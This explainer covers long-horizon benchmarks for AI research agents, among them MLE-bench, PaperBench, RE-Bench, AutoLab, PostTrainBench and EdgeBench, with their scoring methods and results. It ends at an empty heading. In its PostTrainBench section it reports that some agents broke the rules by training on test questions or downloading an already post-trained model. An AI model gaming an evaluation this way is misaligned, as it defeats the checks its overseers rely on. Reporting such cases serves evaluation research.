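# Long-horizon evaluation of AI research agents

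## Research agents and the tests given to them

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. The model itself only produces text. Software around it runs some of that text as commands on a computer and feeds the output back to the model, which then produces the next command. Long-horizon evaluation tries to measure what such agents can do on work that would take a person days or weeks. Most research takes that long, but most tests of agents last minutes or hours.

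Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, called the evidence for this assumption thin. AI companies also use tests of agents' research ability in safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, lists five such tests under AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses such results to judge whether a model has reached "High" capability, which it defines as the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

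### The research loop

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they work, and their accounts fit a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. For an agent, the cycle can be divided into smaller steps. Suppose an agent has to make an image classifier more accurate. It proposes that night-time photographs cause most of the errors and that brightening them would help. It edits the training script to test this, then runs the script, which occupies a graphics processor (GPU) for twenty minutes. The error rate falls from 12.0% to 11.8%. The agent then decides whether to keep the change, repeat the run in case the 0.2-point improvement was luck, or abandon the idea. One turn of this loop can take dozens of commands, because code often fails the first time. Owen's interviewees likewise said that ideas come fairly quickly and that engineering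 and debugging take up much of their time.

Some systems use fixed software rules to decide what to do next. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gives each untested idea a confidence score between 0 and 1. It ranks the ideas by that score divided by one plus the number of earlier attempts at the same problem, so ideas for problems with many attempts rank lower. The agent takes the top idea, changes one thing in the code, runs it and compares the gain with a target it set beforehand. If the gain reaches the target, the agent keeps the change and raises the confidence score. Otherwise, it restores the old code and lowers the score.

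### What a test consists of

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A score describes a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can change the score a lot. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-4o in three harnesses on the same 75 machine learning competitions. The model won medals in 8.7% of them with one harness, 4.4% with another and 0.8% with the third. One difference was that the two weaker harnesses tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while the best one kept prompting the model to improve its score for up to 24 hours. The harness still matters with better models. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in one harness and 51.3% in another on identical tasks.

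The other parts of a test are easy to see in MLE-bench. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset.

The environment is the machine, files, data and instructions the agent starts with. In MLE-bench, that means the competition's description and data, a computer with one GPU, and a tool that checks whether a submission has the right format without revealing its score. The verifier is the program that scores a submission automatically, here by comparing the agent's predictions with answers the agent never saw. The time budget, the wall-clock time allowed for an attempt, is 24 hours. For the human baseline, the results of skilled people on the same task, Chan and colleagues used the competition's leaderboard. The agent gets a bronze medal if its score would have met the cutoff, which ranges from the top 10% to the top 40%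 of teams depending on how many entered. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because in many cases the agents could use newer techniques than the people on the leaderboard had.

A task is verifiable if success is measured by a score that the designers fix in advance and a verifier computes. It is open-ended if nobody knows the best possible answer. A task can be both, though writers often treat the two words as opposites. For example, nobody knows the fastest way to train a small language model to a given quality, but timing two training scripts shows which is faster. The seven research-engineering problems in RE-Bench are of this sort. An explanation of why a model loses track of instructions in long conversations can't be scored by a similar measurement, so somebody who knows the field has to read it.

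### Three clocks

When people call a task long, they may be referring to any of three durations. Working time is how long a skilled person would need to do the task. Running time is how long the agent takes, from its first command to its submission. Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right.

A team may suspect that its language model would learn more if the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, fell more slowly. Testing this takes a one-line code change, which a person can make in ten minutes and an agent in one. The model then has to train for six days before anyone knows whether the change helped. The task has a short working time but a long feedback delay, so an agent's running time is either one minute or about six days, depending on whether training time is counted.

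Published figures mix these clocks. Chan and colleagues sorted their competitions by the time an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution: under two hours for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for the remaining 15. Those estimates exclude the time spent training models, whereas the agent's 24 hours include it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports what people who held or were pursuing machine learning PhDs achieved after 48 hours of effort. The participants worked part-time within a four-week window, and the 48 hours include nights when experiments ran unattended.

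A long running time is also weak evidence of sustained work. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Starace and colleagues let OpenAI's o1 work for 36 hours on replicating papers, and its scores mostly levelled off after the first hour. Newer agents gain more from long runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes one that won medals in 54 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, counting the best of three attempts at each, though it had won 35 of those medals within the first four hours.

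### Six weeks of a project

A hypothetical but typical project shows how time passes in research. A researcher wants a language model to read long documents with less computation. The step that requires the most computation is attention, in which the model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares each word with only a selection of the earlier ones. She wants to know whether it can replace full attention without making the model worse.

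She starts with small models that train in forty minutes. In her first design, an extra network picks out the earlier words worth comparing. By the end of week one, the model's quality hasn't dropped, but it runs slower than before because picking the words takes more time than it saves, so she drops the design.

In week two she tries a fixed pattern that covers the nearest 500 words and every fiftieth word before them. It beats full attention, which should have made her suspicious, but she builds on the result for three days before finding a bug that gives the model the word it is supposed to predict. With the bug fixed, the pattern is only as good as full attention, but it is faster, which is enough for her purposes.

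So in week three she starts the main run, on a model twenty times larger. It takes nine days on a shared cluster, during which she writes evaluation code and restarts the run once after a machine fails. When it finishes in week four, the new model's average prediction error matches the full-attention model's, but it fails far more often on questions that depend on a detail from forty pages earlier. She could not have seen this in the small models, because they fail such questions with either kind of attention.

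She tries twice to repair the pattern, and both attempts fail. Then, partly to find out where the damage is, she restores full attention in three of the model's 24 layers and trains it briefly, and most of the lost ability returns. By the end of week five, she wants to know instead which layers need full attention and why those layers do. She spends week six running experiments on this question, repeating them with different random seeds, and writing a draft. The nine-day run becomes background to a question she had not thought of when she started it.

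All of this is ordinary. One of Owen's interviewees had spent "at least a month" on variants of sparse attention. OpenAI has collected 41 bugs like the one in week two from its own research experiments and uses them as a test. Each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix.

Owen also showed the interviewees a sample test task that could be part of the same project. The agent receives code and a trained model, replaces the attention with sparse attention, trains the model a little further, and measures how well it does. One researcher thought an agent that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that the task would take "hours or days in a multi-month project".

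A benchmark could reduce that slice to a one-hour task. The agent gets working code, a small model and a sparse pattern to implement, and is scored on prediction error at some minimum speed. The task keeps much of the real work, since the agent still has to read unfamiliar code, write a fast implementation, notice when a result is too good, and tune the settings. Each training run takes four minutes, so the agent can check its score a dozen times within the hour, whereas the researcher waited nine days to see one result.

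Someone else has already chosen the question, however, and has decided to measure average prediction error, an assumption that the nine-day run overturned. An agent that suspected this was the wrong measure would gain nothing by saying so, because the verifier checks only the score. A bad idea also does much less damage in this task than in longer research, because a dead end takes up only a few minutes of the hour and is easier to abandon than one that has already taken a week.

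### The range of tests

Existing tests differ in how much of a research project they include. In PaperBench, the agent reads a recent machine learning paper and writes code from scratch to reproduce its results. In PostTrainBench, the agent is given a small language model and trains it to do better on a set of questions or exercises. Shadow evaluations include the most, since the agent works on the research question of a paper that is not yet public.

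| Kind of task | Example | Agent's time budget | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing papers | PaperBench | 12 hours | A language model, with a checklist written with the paper's authors |
| Kaggle competitions | MLE-bench | 24 hours | A verifier, against human leaderboards |
| Optimisation | PostTrainBench | 10 hours | A verifier, from the trained model's test results |
| Open research questions | Shadow evaluations | 6 days | The unpublished paper's authors |

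MLE-bench and PaperBench both come from OpenAI, and both are now partly outdated. When MLE-bench appeared in October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions within 24 hours. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% with the same time limit and 76.0% with 48 hours. OpenAI has since replaced the competitions that no longer distinguished between models with problems from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72. It now scores a solution by its rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power, instead of using the human leaderboard as the standard. Agents may also see their score on the test data for up to three submissions, which further shortens the feedback delay.

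PaperBench dates from April 2025 and covers 20 papers. Its checklists break the papers down into 8,316 requirements, each of which a submission passes or fails, and the score is a weighted average of the results. Grading by hand took experts tens of hours per paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead. Its grading scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders. The best agent in their main experiment scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

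OpenAI still ran half of PaperBench on its GPT-5.2-Codex model in December 2025, but did not include the test in its list for GPT-5.4 the following March. Others still use it, mostly to compare harnesses. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) presents a harness that scored 10 to 11 points above the strongest alternative with the same model, and *CLEAR* (2026) uses PaperBench with a budget of 24 hours per task.

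The easier job of rerunning a study with its authors' own code and data is nearly too simple to be a useful test of agents. CORE-Bench tests this job, and Nadgir and colleagues found that one agent completed all 39 tasks correctly on a corrected version. The team behind Princeton University's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has declared the benchmark solved.

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, tested ten agent configurations on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. For 71 tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction.

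## RE-Bench: seven machine learning problems with expert baselines

Research engineering is the part of AI research that involves getting code, models and training runs to work and then improving them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, released a benchmark for it, *RE-Bench*, in November 2024 (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). *RE-Bench* gave AI agents and human experts the same seven open-ended problems, a more direct comparison than MLE-bench's use of old leaderboards.

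Each environment comes with a starting solution that has plenty of room for improvement. The designers also prepared a strong reference solution and measure submissions against it. The agent can try anything the rules permit and check its score as it works.

In one environment, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words. With the lists in the wrong order, the model mistakes one word for another and its predictions become nonsense. The agent has to make it predict text well again. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, mentioned two approaches: analysing the model to find out how the embeddings were scrambled, and training it further. He said engineers need roughly eight hours to do "decently well" on such tasks.

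In another environment, the agent builds a model that fills in missing words without most of the standard components. The rules permit little more than basic arithmetic, matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinear function. A third problem, making a training script run faster, illustrates how the scoring works.

### From instructions to score

Amazon ran its Nova models on RE-Bench before releasing them. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what one of the models did with the training script. The script fine-tunes a language model, which means it trains an existing model further on new data. It runs on four H100s, Nvidia GPUs built for data centers. The agent's task is to cut the running time while leaving the final model practically unchanged.

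The second condition matters because the easiest way to speed up training is to do less of it. The scorer therefore compares the trained model's weights with the weights that the script should produce. It calculates the L1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding weights. If this sum is too large, the submission gets no valid score.

Nova 2.0 Lite began sensibly by reading the file that launches the training and the file that holds its settings. It then raised the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, to 32. Larger batches often make better use of a GPU, but with 9,600 examples, a batch size of 16 gives 600 adjustments and a batch size of 32 gives 300, so the model ends up with different weights. The scorer rejected the result. The agent undid another of its changes and eventually found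 a valid solution by trial and error. Krishna and colleagues remark that the search would have been more efficient if the agent had better understood how training settings interact.

A running time in seconds can't be averaged with a prediction error, so the designers put all seven raw scores on a common scale, on which the starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

normalized score = (result − start) ÷ (reference − start)

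As a hypothetical example, suppose the original script takes 240 seconds and the reference solution takes 80. An agent that gets the time down to 120 seconds has saved 120 of the 160 seconds that the reference saves, so it scores 0.75. At 60 seconds it would score 1.125. Scores above 1 are possible because the reference is a strong solution, not an upper limit.

The choice of raw measure affects these scores. Engineers often think of speed in ratios, so that going from 240 seconds to 120 is as big an improvement as going from 120 to 60. If the scorer took the logarithm of the running time before applying the formula, the agent with 120 seconds would score 0.63 instead of 0.75. A score of 0.5 may also reflect different amounts of skill in different environments, because the score depends on how bad the starting solution was and how good the reference is. Both problems also affect averages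 over the seven environments.

An attempt can also score nothing for a trivial reason. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Nova model's attempt at the scrambled embeddings problem. The agent worked out from a series of error messages that the damaged model had 13 layers and 1,600 numbers per embedding, where it had assumed 12 and 768. It then submitted a model file with a missing entry, which crashed the scorer. On the missing-words problem, the same agent produced a model that ran after several rounds of matching old weights to new components, but the model's error stayed at about 7.84, the level of the model it had started from. In the usual units, an error of 7.84 means the model was about as unsure of each missing word as if it were choosing among 2,500 equally likely ones. The agent had spent its effort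 getting the code to run and made no attempt to improve the result.

### Experts and agents in 2024

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, or about ten attempts per environment. Of these, 82% scored above zero, meaning they achieved some improvement, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

The first figure shows that a skilled person who has never seen the problem can make some progress in a working day. The second shows that the problems are difficult, since about three-quarters of the attempts were still short of the reference when time ran out. They are eight-hour tasks only in the sense that the designers set an eight-hour limit, because an open-ended problem has no natural finishing time.

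When the total time budget per environment was short, the best agents scored higher than the experts. The experts gained more from additional time and were ahead when each side had a total of 32 hours. One likely reason for the agents' early lead is that they write code very quickly, so an agent can edit and test a script several times while a person is still reading the instructions. This advantage shrinks once the agent has made the obvious changes and further progress depends on understanding why the last change failed.

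*FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents' strategies, credits RE-Bench with showing how scores develop over time, whereas most benchmarks report only the final score. But it counts RE-Bench among the benchmarks that don't standardize the harness, so one agent may beat another merely because it has a better code editor.

### Best-of-k and the 32-hour budget

Each total budget in this comparison may be split across several attempts. Wijk and colleagues used best-of-k, in which k independent attempts share the budget and only the best one counts.

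The effect can be large. If a single run succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of four independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59. With 16 runs, the probability rises to 0.97, even though the agent is no better at the task.

Running many attempts and keeping the best works only if there is a way to identify the best one. RE-Bench's scorer does this with almost no effort, so the strategy is a good one there. Someone who had to choose one of the four results at random would again have a 0.2 probability of success. If an expert needed a day to judge each result, as could easily happen with an explanation or a draft paper, judging 16 runs would take 16 days.

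The calculation also assumes that the chance of success is the same for every problem. If an agent solves half of all problems with probability 0.4 and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 0.2, but four runs per problem raise the average only to 0.44, and it can never exceed 0.5. More runs help when the agent failed by bad luck, but not when it lacks an ability that the problem requires.

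The same arithmetic applies to the human experts. Each of their attempts lasted eight hours, so their score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts. If each attempt had a 24% chance of matching the reference, the best of four would match it 67% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some environments are harder than others, but the calculation still shows how much taking the best of four raises the experts' 32-hour score.

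Four separate eight-hour attempts are very different from a four-day project. The fourth attempt starts again from the starting solution, without what was learned in the first three, and may well run into the same dead end. Best-of-k also doesn't combine improvements from different attempts. If one attempt finds a faster way to load the data and another removes an unnecessary step from the script, best-of-k keeps only one of these changes, whereas someone working for four days straight would use both. And a nine-hour training run doesn't fit into any of the attempts, so none of them can include a decision that depends on its outcome.

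Starting afresh helps an agent that has become stuck on a bad idea. This was valuable for the agents of 2024, many of which stopped making progress early, as o1 did on PaperBench. But because of the restarts, the 32-hour comparison provides no evidence of how well either side sustains work for 32 hours. It may also understate the experts' lead, since a person who had spent a day learning the problem would probably have used the second day better than a newcomer.

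Some later benchmarks show the effect of repeated runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a set of optimisation tasks designed like those in RE-Bench, with a weak starting solution, an expert reference and a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent gets three runs, and the results include both the average and the best score. An agent that scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a best score of 0.9 but an average of 0.4, and a company that could afford only one run should care about the average.

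### Results since 2024

The experts' lead was measured against agents that are now two years old and several generations behind current ones. Later RE-Bench results vary in quality. Amazon's two reports describe its agents' attempts but give no overall scores. For the first report, METR examined the full records of Nova Premier's work on six tasks, removed errors caused by the harness, and rescored the submissions by hand. Krishna and colleagues report that every solution either failed to work or fell well short of the reference. METR also concluded, mainly from RE-Bench records and standard benchmarks that Amazon shared, that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. A system crosses that threshold only if it could replace human researchers entirely, so a model could do well on all seven problems and still fall below it.

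Neither Nova model was among the strongest of its time, however, and the results for leading models are very different. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline at the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a given quality as fast as possible. The task closely resembles RE-Bench's problems, with a clear score that a program can compute. METR now uses a restricted version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test new models. After trying Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its Budget NanoGPT Speedrun result and information from Anthropic.

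These results don't convert into RE-Bench scores, but they make it unwise to cite the 2024 comparison as evidence that people still do better than agents on such problems when given more time. RE-Bench's design remains useful, as does its human data, which would be expensive to collect again. Running agents on it isn't cheap either. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built to run on a single GPU, lists RE-Bench as too large for one, with runs of 8 to 32 hours and a cost of about $123.

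### Differences from a real project

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reused the seven environments to estimate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They point out that benchmark designers isolate work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit. This makes the result easier to interpret but removes much of what surrounds that work in a real project.

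The most obvious thing RE-Bench leaves out is choosing the problem. Its designers have already decided that the training script is worth speeding up, and the reference solution proves that it can be done. In the sparse-attention project, finding the question worth asking took five weeks. ResearchGym's table marks RE-Bench as only partly open-ended or creative, and as lacking the full cycle from idea to execution. The format can't include the choice of problem, because if agents chose their own, the designers would have no starting solution, reference solution or common scale.

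The measure of success is also known from the start. The designers could loosen this a little by stating only a purpose, such as making a model useful for long documents, and hiding the test, so that the agent would have to decide what to measure as it worked. But the hidden test would still contain only what its designers had thought of. METR has used tasks outside this format to cover more open-ended work. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, included Sunlight alongside the speedrun. In Sunlight, the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report on it (METR, 2026).

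Quick scoring is easier to change, at least in principle, because designers keep experiments short for practical reasons. *AutoLab* (2026), a later benchmark with tasks that last hours, deliberately uses small models and short training runs in some tasks so that agents can go through several rounds of improvement before time runs out and the tests remain affordable. With a larger budget, the experiments could be much bigger. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several American universities, has published sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, compared with at most 32 H100-hours for an eight-hour attempt at RE-Bench's training script.

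Bigger experiments don't necessarily mean longer waits, though. One of OpenRSI's samples needs 18,432 H100-hours, which would take 192 days on four GPUs but about 18 hours on a thousand. The important factor for the agent is the number of decisions it has to make before the evidence comes in. A designer could test this with less compute by keeping the experiments small and withholding the score for a few hours. OpenRSI's tasks also keep a fixed verifier, so they come closer to real AI development in scale but not in the choice of problem or measure.

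People who work on a codebase have unwritten knowledge about it, called context. A maintainer remembers past bugs, knows where to look for new ones, and can tell whether the organization wants a quick repair or a thorough one. Kwa and colleagues, who use the term, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own software. RE-Bench largely avoids this problem because its tasks are self-contained and come with instructions that an outsider can follow.

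A benchmark could instead use a large, poorly documented codebase, but its designers would then have to decide whom to compare the agent with. With the same performance, the agent might look fast compared with newcomers and slow compared with the maintainers.

RE-Bench also ends at submission. If an agent speeds up the script with a change that nobody else can understand, or one that will break with the next version of a library, its score doesn't drop. In a real project, the person who made the change may have to repair it a month later. A second stage, in which the same agent or a different one has to build on the submitted code, could test some of this. It would make the comparison less clean, since participants would start that stage with different code.

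Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such differences matter. They rated their longer tasks, including RE-Bench's, on 16 features that make work messier, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but performance improved over time at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is evidence against the idea that agents improve only on tidy problems. However, even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the finding doesn't show whether agents improve at a similar rate on tasks without automatic scoring.

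### People and agents on the same task

The remaining gap is that participants in RE-Bench work alone, whereas researchers ask each other for advice, review each other's code and, increasingly, hand parts of the work to agents. A person who sees that an agent is heading for a dead end can save it hours, and an agent can test many settings while the person thinks about what to try next. RE-Bench scores people and agents separately, so it doesn't measure how well they work together.

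For METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

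The pilot's results shouldn't be compared directly with RE-Bench's, although the goal and the eight hours closely match RE-Bench's training-script environment. RE-Bench tested people and agents separately, while every participant in the pilot worked with an AI model. The pilot also counts only the hours when the person was active, even if the agent kept working during a lunch break. Because nobody worked without AI, the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one and doesn't measure how much either helped.

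The strength of the design is random assignment. In everyday use, the keenest or most skilled researchers may adopt a new model first, and their results would make it look better than it is. Random assignment removes that bias, although in a small group one unusually good engineer can still shift the result. Reporting the difference in hours rather than scores also helps, because most people understand a saving of three and a half hours better than a gain of 0.1 on a normalized scale.

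The figure in hours can still make a small difference look large, because progress on such a task usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 240 seconds to 100 in the first four hours, and then only to 95 in the next four. A newer model that got them to 95 seconds in 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, although the two groups' running times differed by only about five seconds after four hours. The speed-up also applies to only one task, with a fixed goal and a quick score, and METR presents the note as a pilot of the method, with less review than its full research reports.

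## Longer optimisation tasks, from two hours to a day

Several benchmarks from 2026 keep RE-Bench's fixed score and automatic verifier but have more tasks and allow up to a day per attempt. Most also record how an agent's score changes during the attempt. These records help show whether an agent with more hours builds on what it has learned or merely gets more tries, a question that RE-Bench's restarts leave unanswered.

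### Persistence in AutoLab

*AutoLab* has 36 tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In fifteen, the agent speeds up ordinary software, such as a program that sorts numbers or encrypts data. Ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve code for GPUs. The agent starts with a working program that is deliberately far from the best possible. On the software tasks, the designers' reference solution is typically at least ten times as fast.

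For speed, the score depends on the ratio between running times:

score = ½ × log(start ÷ result) ÷ log(start ÷ reference)

The starting program scores 0, the reference solution scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1, so agents have room to beat the reference. One two-hour task is to speed up a program that computes attention. The starting program takes 750 milliseconds, and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 edited and measured the program 44 times in about 40 minutes and cut the time to 18 milliseconds, which scored about 0.93. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped soon afterwards.

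*AutoLab* tested 17 models, with three attempts per task, and found that a model's persistence in measuring, editing and using the results predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.36, which the AutoLab team attributes mainly to its tendency to stop early.

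This correlation doesn't prove that persistence causes high scores, since a better model may keep going because it still has ideas worth trying. In a more direct test of the cause, the team ran 25 of the tasks in a different harness, with its instructions rewritten to tell agents not to submit their first working version. Two of the smaller models, MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 0.20 and 0.13 higher than in the usual harness. GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower, which would be surprising if stopping early were its main weakness. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so the new instructions may not explain all of the change.

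Some models had the opposite problem and used up the whole budget without submitting anything. In 9 of its 12 attempts at the GPU tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, because it reasoned for so long before each one. Newer models do better on the same tasks. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.74 in *Beyond Final Scores*, though in yet another harness.

### A hidden test score

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, has 29 machine learning tasks and allows 24 hours for each. An agent may submit any number of solutions, and after each one it sees a validation score and the time left. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the verifier also computes a test score on other data, which the agent never sees.

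The hidden score is meant to detect overfitting, which means improving on the data at hand without improving in general. Long runs make this more likely, because an agent that tries enough variants will find one that scores well by chance. Suppose an agent trains 100 image classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and checks each on 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will probably score about 83% by chance alone, and the three-point gain would disappear on new images.

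Bespoke Labs converts each raw score to a reward between 0 and 1, on a scale where a trivial solution gets about 0 and a strong reference solution usually gets 0.5. An agent's result on a task is the average of its hidden reward over time:

AUARC = Σ(rᵢ × Δtᵢ) ÷ T

The letters stand for "area under the autoresearch curve". rᵢ is the hidden reward of the agent's current best submission during one stretch of the run, Δtᵢ is the length of that stretch, and T is the total running time. If an agent has a reward of 0.2 for 6 hours and then 0.5 for the remaining 18, its result is (0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 18) ÷ 24 = 0.425. An agent that makes the same improvement after 18 hours gets only 0.275, although both finish with equally good solutions. The hidden reward can fall during a run because the current best submission is the one with the highest validation score, and a new submission may have a higher validation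 score but a lower hidden reward.

The length of the test affects which of the two leading models comes first. GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and had the higher hidden reward for about three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 led after that, but its average reward since the start of the run did not pass Astra's until hour 22, and then only narrowly. A two-hour test would have favored Astra on both measures. At 12 hours, Fable 5.1 had the better solution and Astra the better average, so the winner would have depended on the measure.

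The models also differed in how often they only tuned the settings of an existing method, such as the learning rate. Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 rounds of work from each model. Tuning accounted for 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds and 27.5% of Astra's, compared with 7.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.0% for Fable 5.1. The two Claude models sometimes compared several variants on their own before submitting one, so some of their tuning may have taken place between the classified rounds. The figures therefore can't show that less tuning leads to better research.

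Another experiment suggests that a large part of what agents gain from long runs is knowledge of which approach works, which they can apply in much less time. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier long runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents at the start of a much shorter run, limited to 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Opus 5's average reward from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full-length run. It raised Muse Spark 1.3's average from 0.403 to 0.447, almost equal to its full-length result of 0.449.

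### Ten hours to train a model

A base model has learned to predict text but is poor at following instructions. Companies turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to agents. In each attempt, the agent trains one of four small base models to do well on one of seven tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, coding, medical advice and creative writing. The agent has ten hours, one H100 and internet access, but no starting code or training data.

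In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, better at writing short programs. The agent began by training it on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the training was 38% complete and needed another nine hours, which was more than the limit allowed. The command timed out with just under four hours left. The agent had spent more than half of its time on a run that it could have ruled out with a short trial and some arithmetic. It then cut the training set to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the test problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

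The best agent in the original study, Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across all the pairings, while the companies' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The base models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Ten hours of training by the best agent therefore produced an average about five points higher than adding worked examples to the prompt did.

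The comparison with the official models is unequal. Companies can spend thousands of GPU hours on post-training, but they aim for a model that is good at many things, whereas the agent trains for a single test. This narrower goal helps explain the agents' few wins. On function calling, in which a model writes correctly formed commands for other software, one agent brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's version. Some agents also broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had post-trained. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such violations and gave the offending runs the base model's score.

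Agents have since closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. It scored higher on function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

### The value of the later hours

The largest of the new benchmarks, *EdgeBench* (2026), comes from the Chinese company ByteDance. It has 134 tasks, of which 39 are in science and machine learning. The others include software engineering, mathematical proofs and games. The designers estimate that human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task. Agents get at least 12 hours. An agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate judge and continue working while the judge applies hidden tests or grading criteria and returns a score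 or comments.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It thus earned about three-quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time. *EdgeBench* describes the average score after t hours with this formula:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that score, and β sets how steeply it rises. If, hypothetically, S_max were 60 points, t_mid one hour and β 1, an agent would score 30 points after one hour, 45 after three and 54 after nine. The agent keeps improving, but each further gain takes much longer than the last.

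ByteDance presents this as a scaling law because the formula fits the averages almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The close fit is less remarkable than it sounds, because the curve tracks the best score so far, averaged over many tasks, and such a curve can only rise and will usually flatten. Three other S-shaped formulas fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for ByteDance's formula. More usefully, a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the averages for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. Benchmark designers could use this to shorten runs if they need only the average over many tasks.

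Individual runs are much less predictable. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 times in 12 hours, but only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came after more than four hours, when the judge's scores for each part of the analysis showed that the agent's account of the colliding objects' motion was the main weakness. The agent concentrated on that part for an hour and raised its score from 64 to 89.

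The five models in *EdgeBench* ranked in the same order after 2 hours as after 12. This is partly because the gaps between them were large, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 narrowed from 3.7 points to 1.9 over that time. Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts had similar scores, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025.

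### One long run or several short ones

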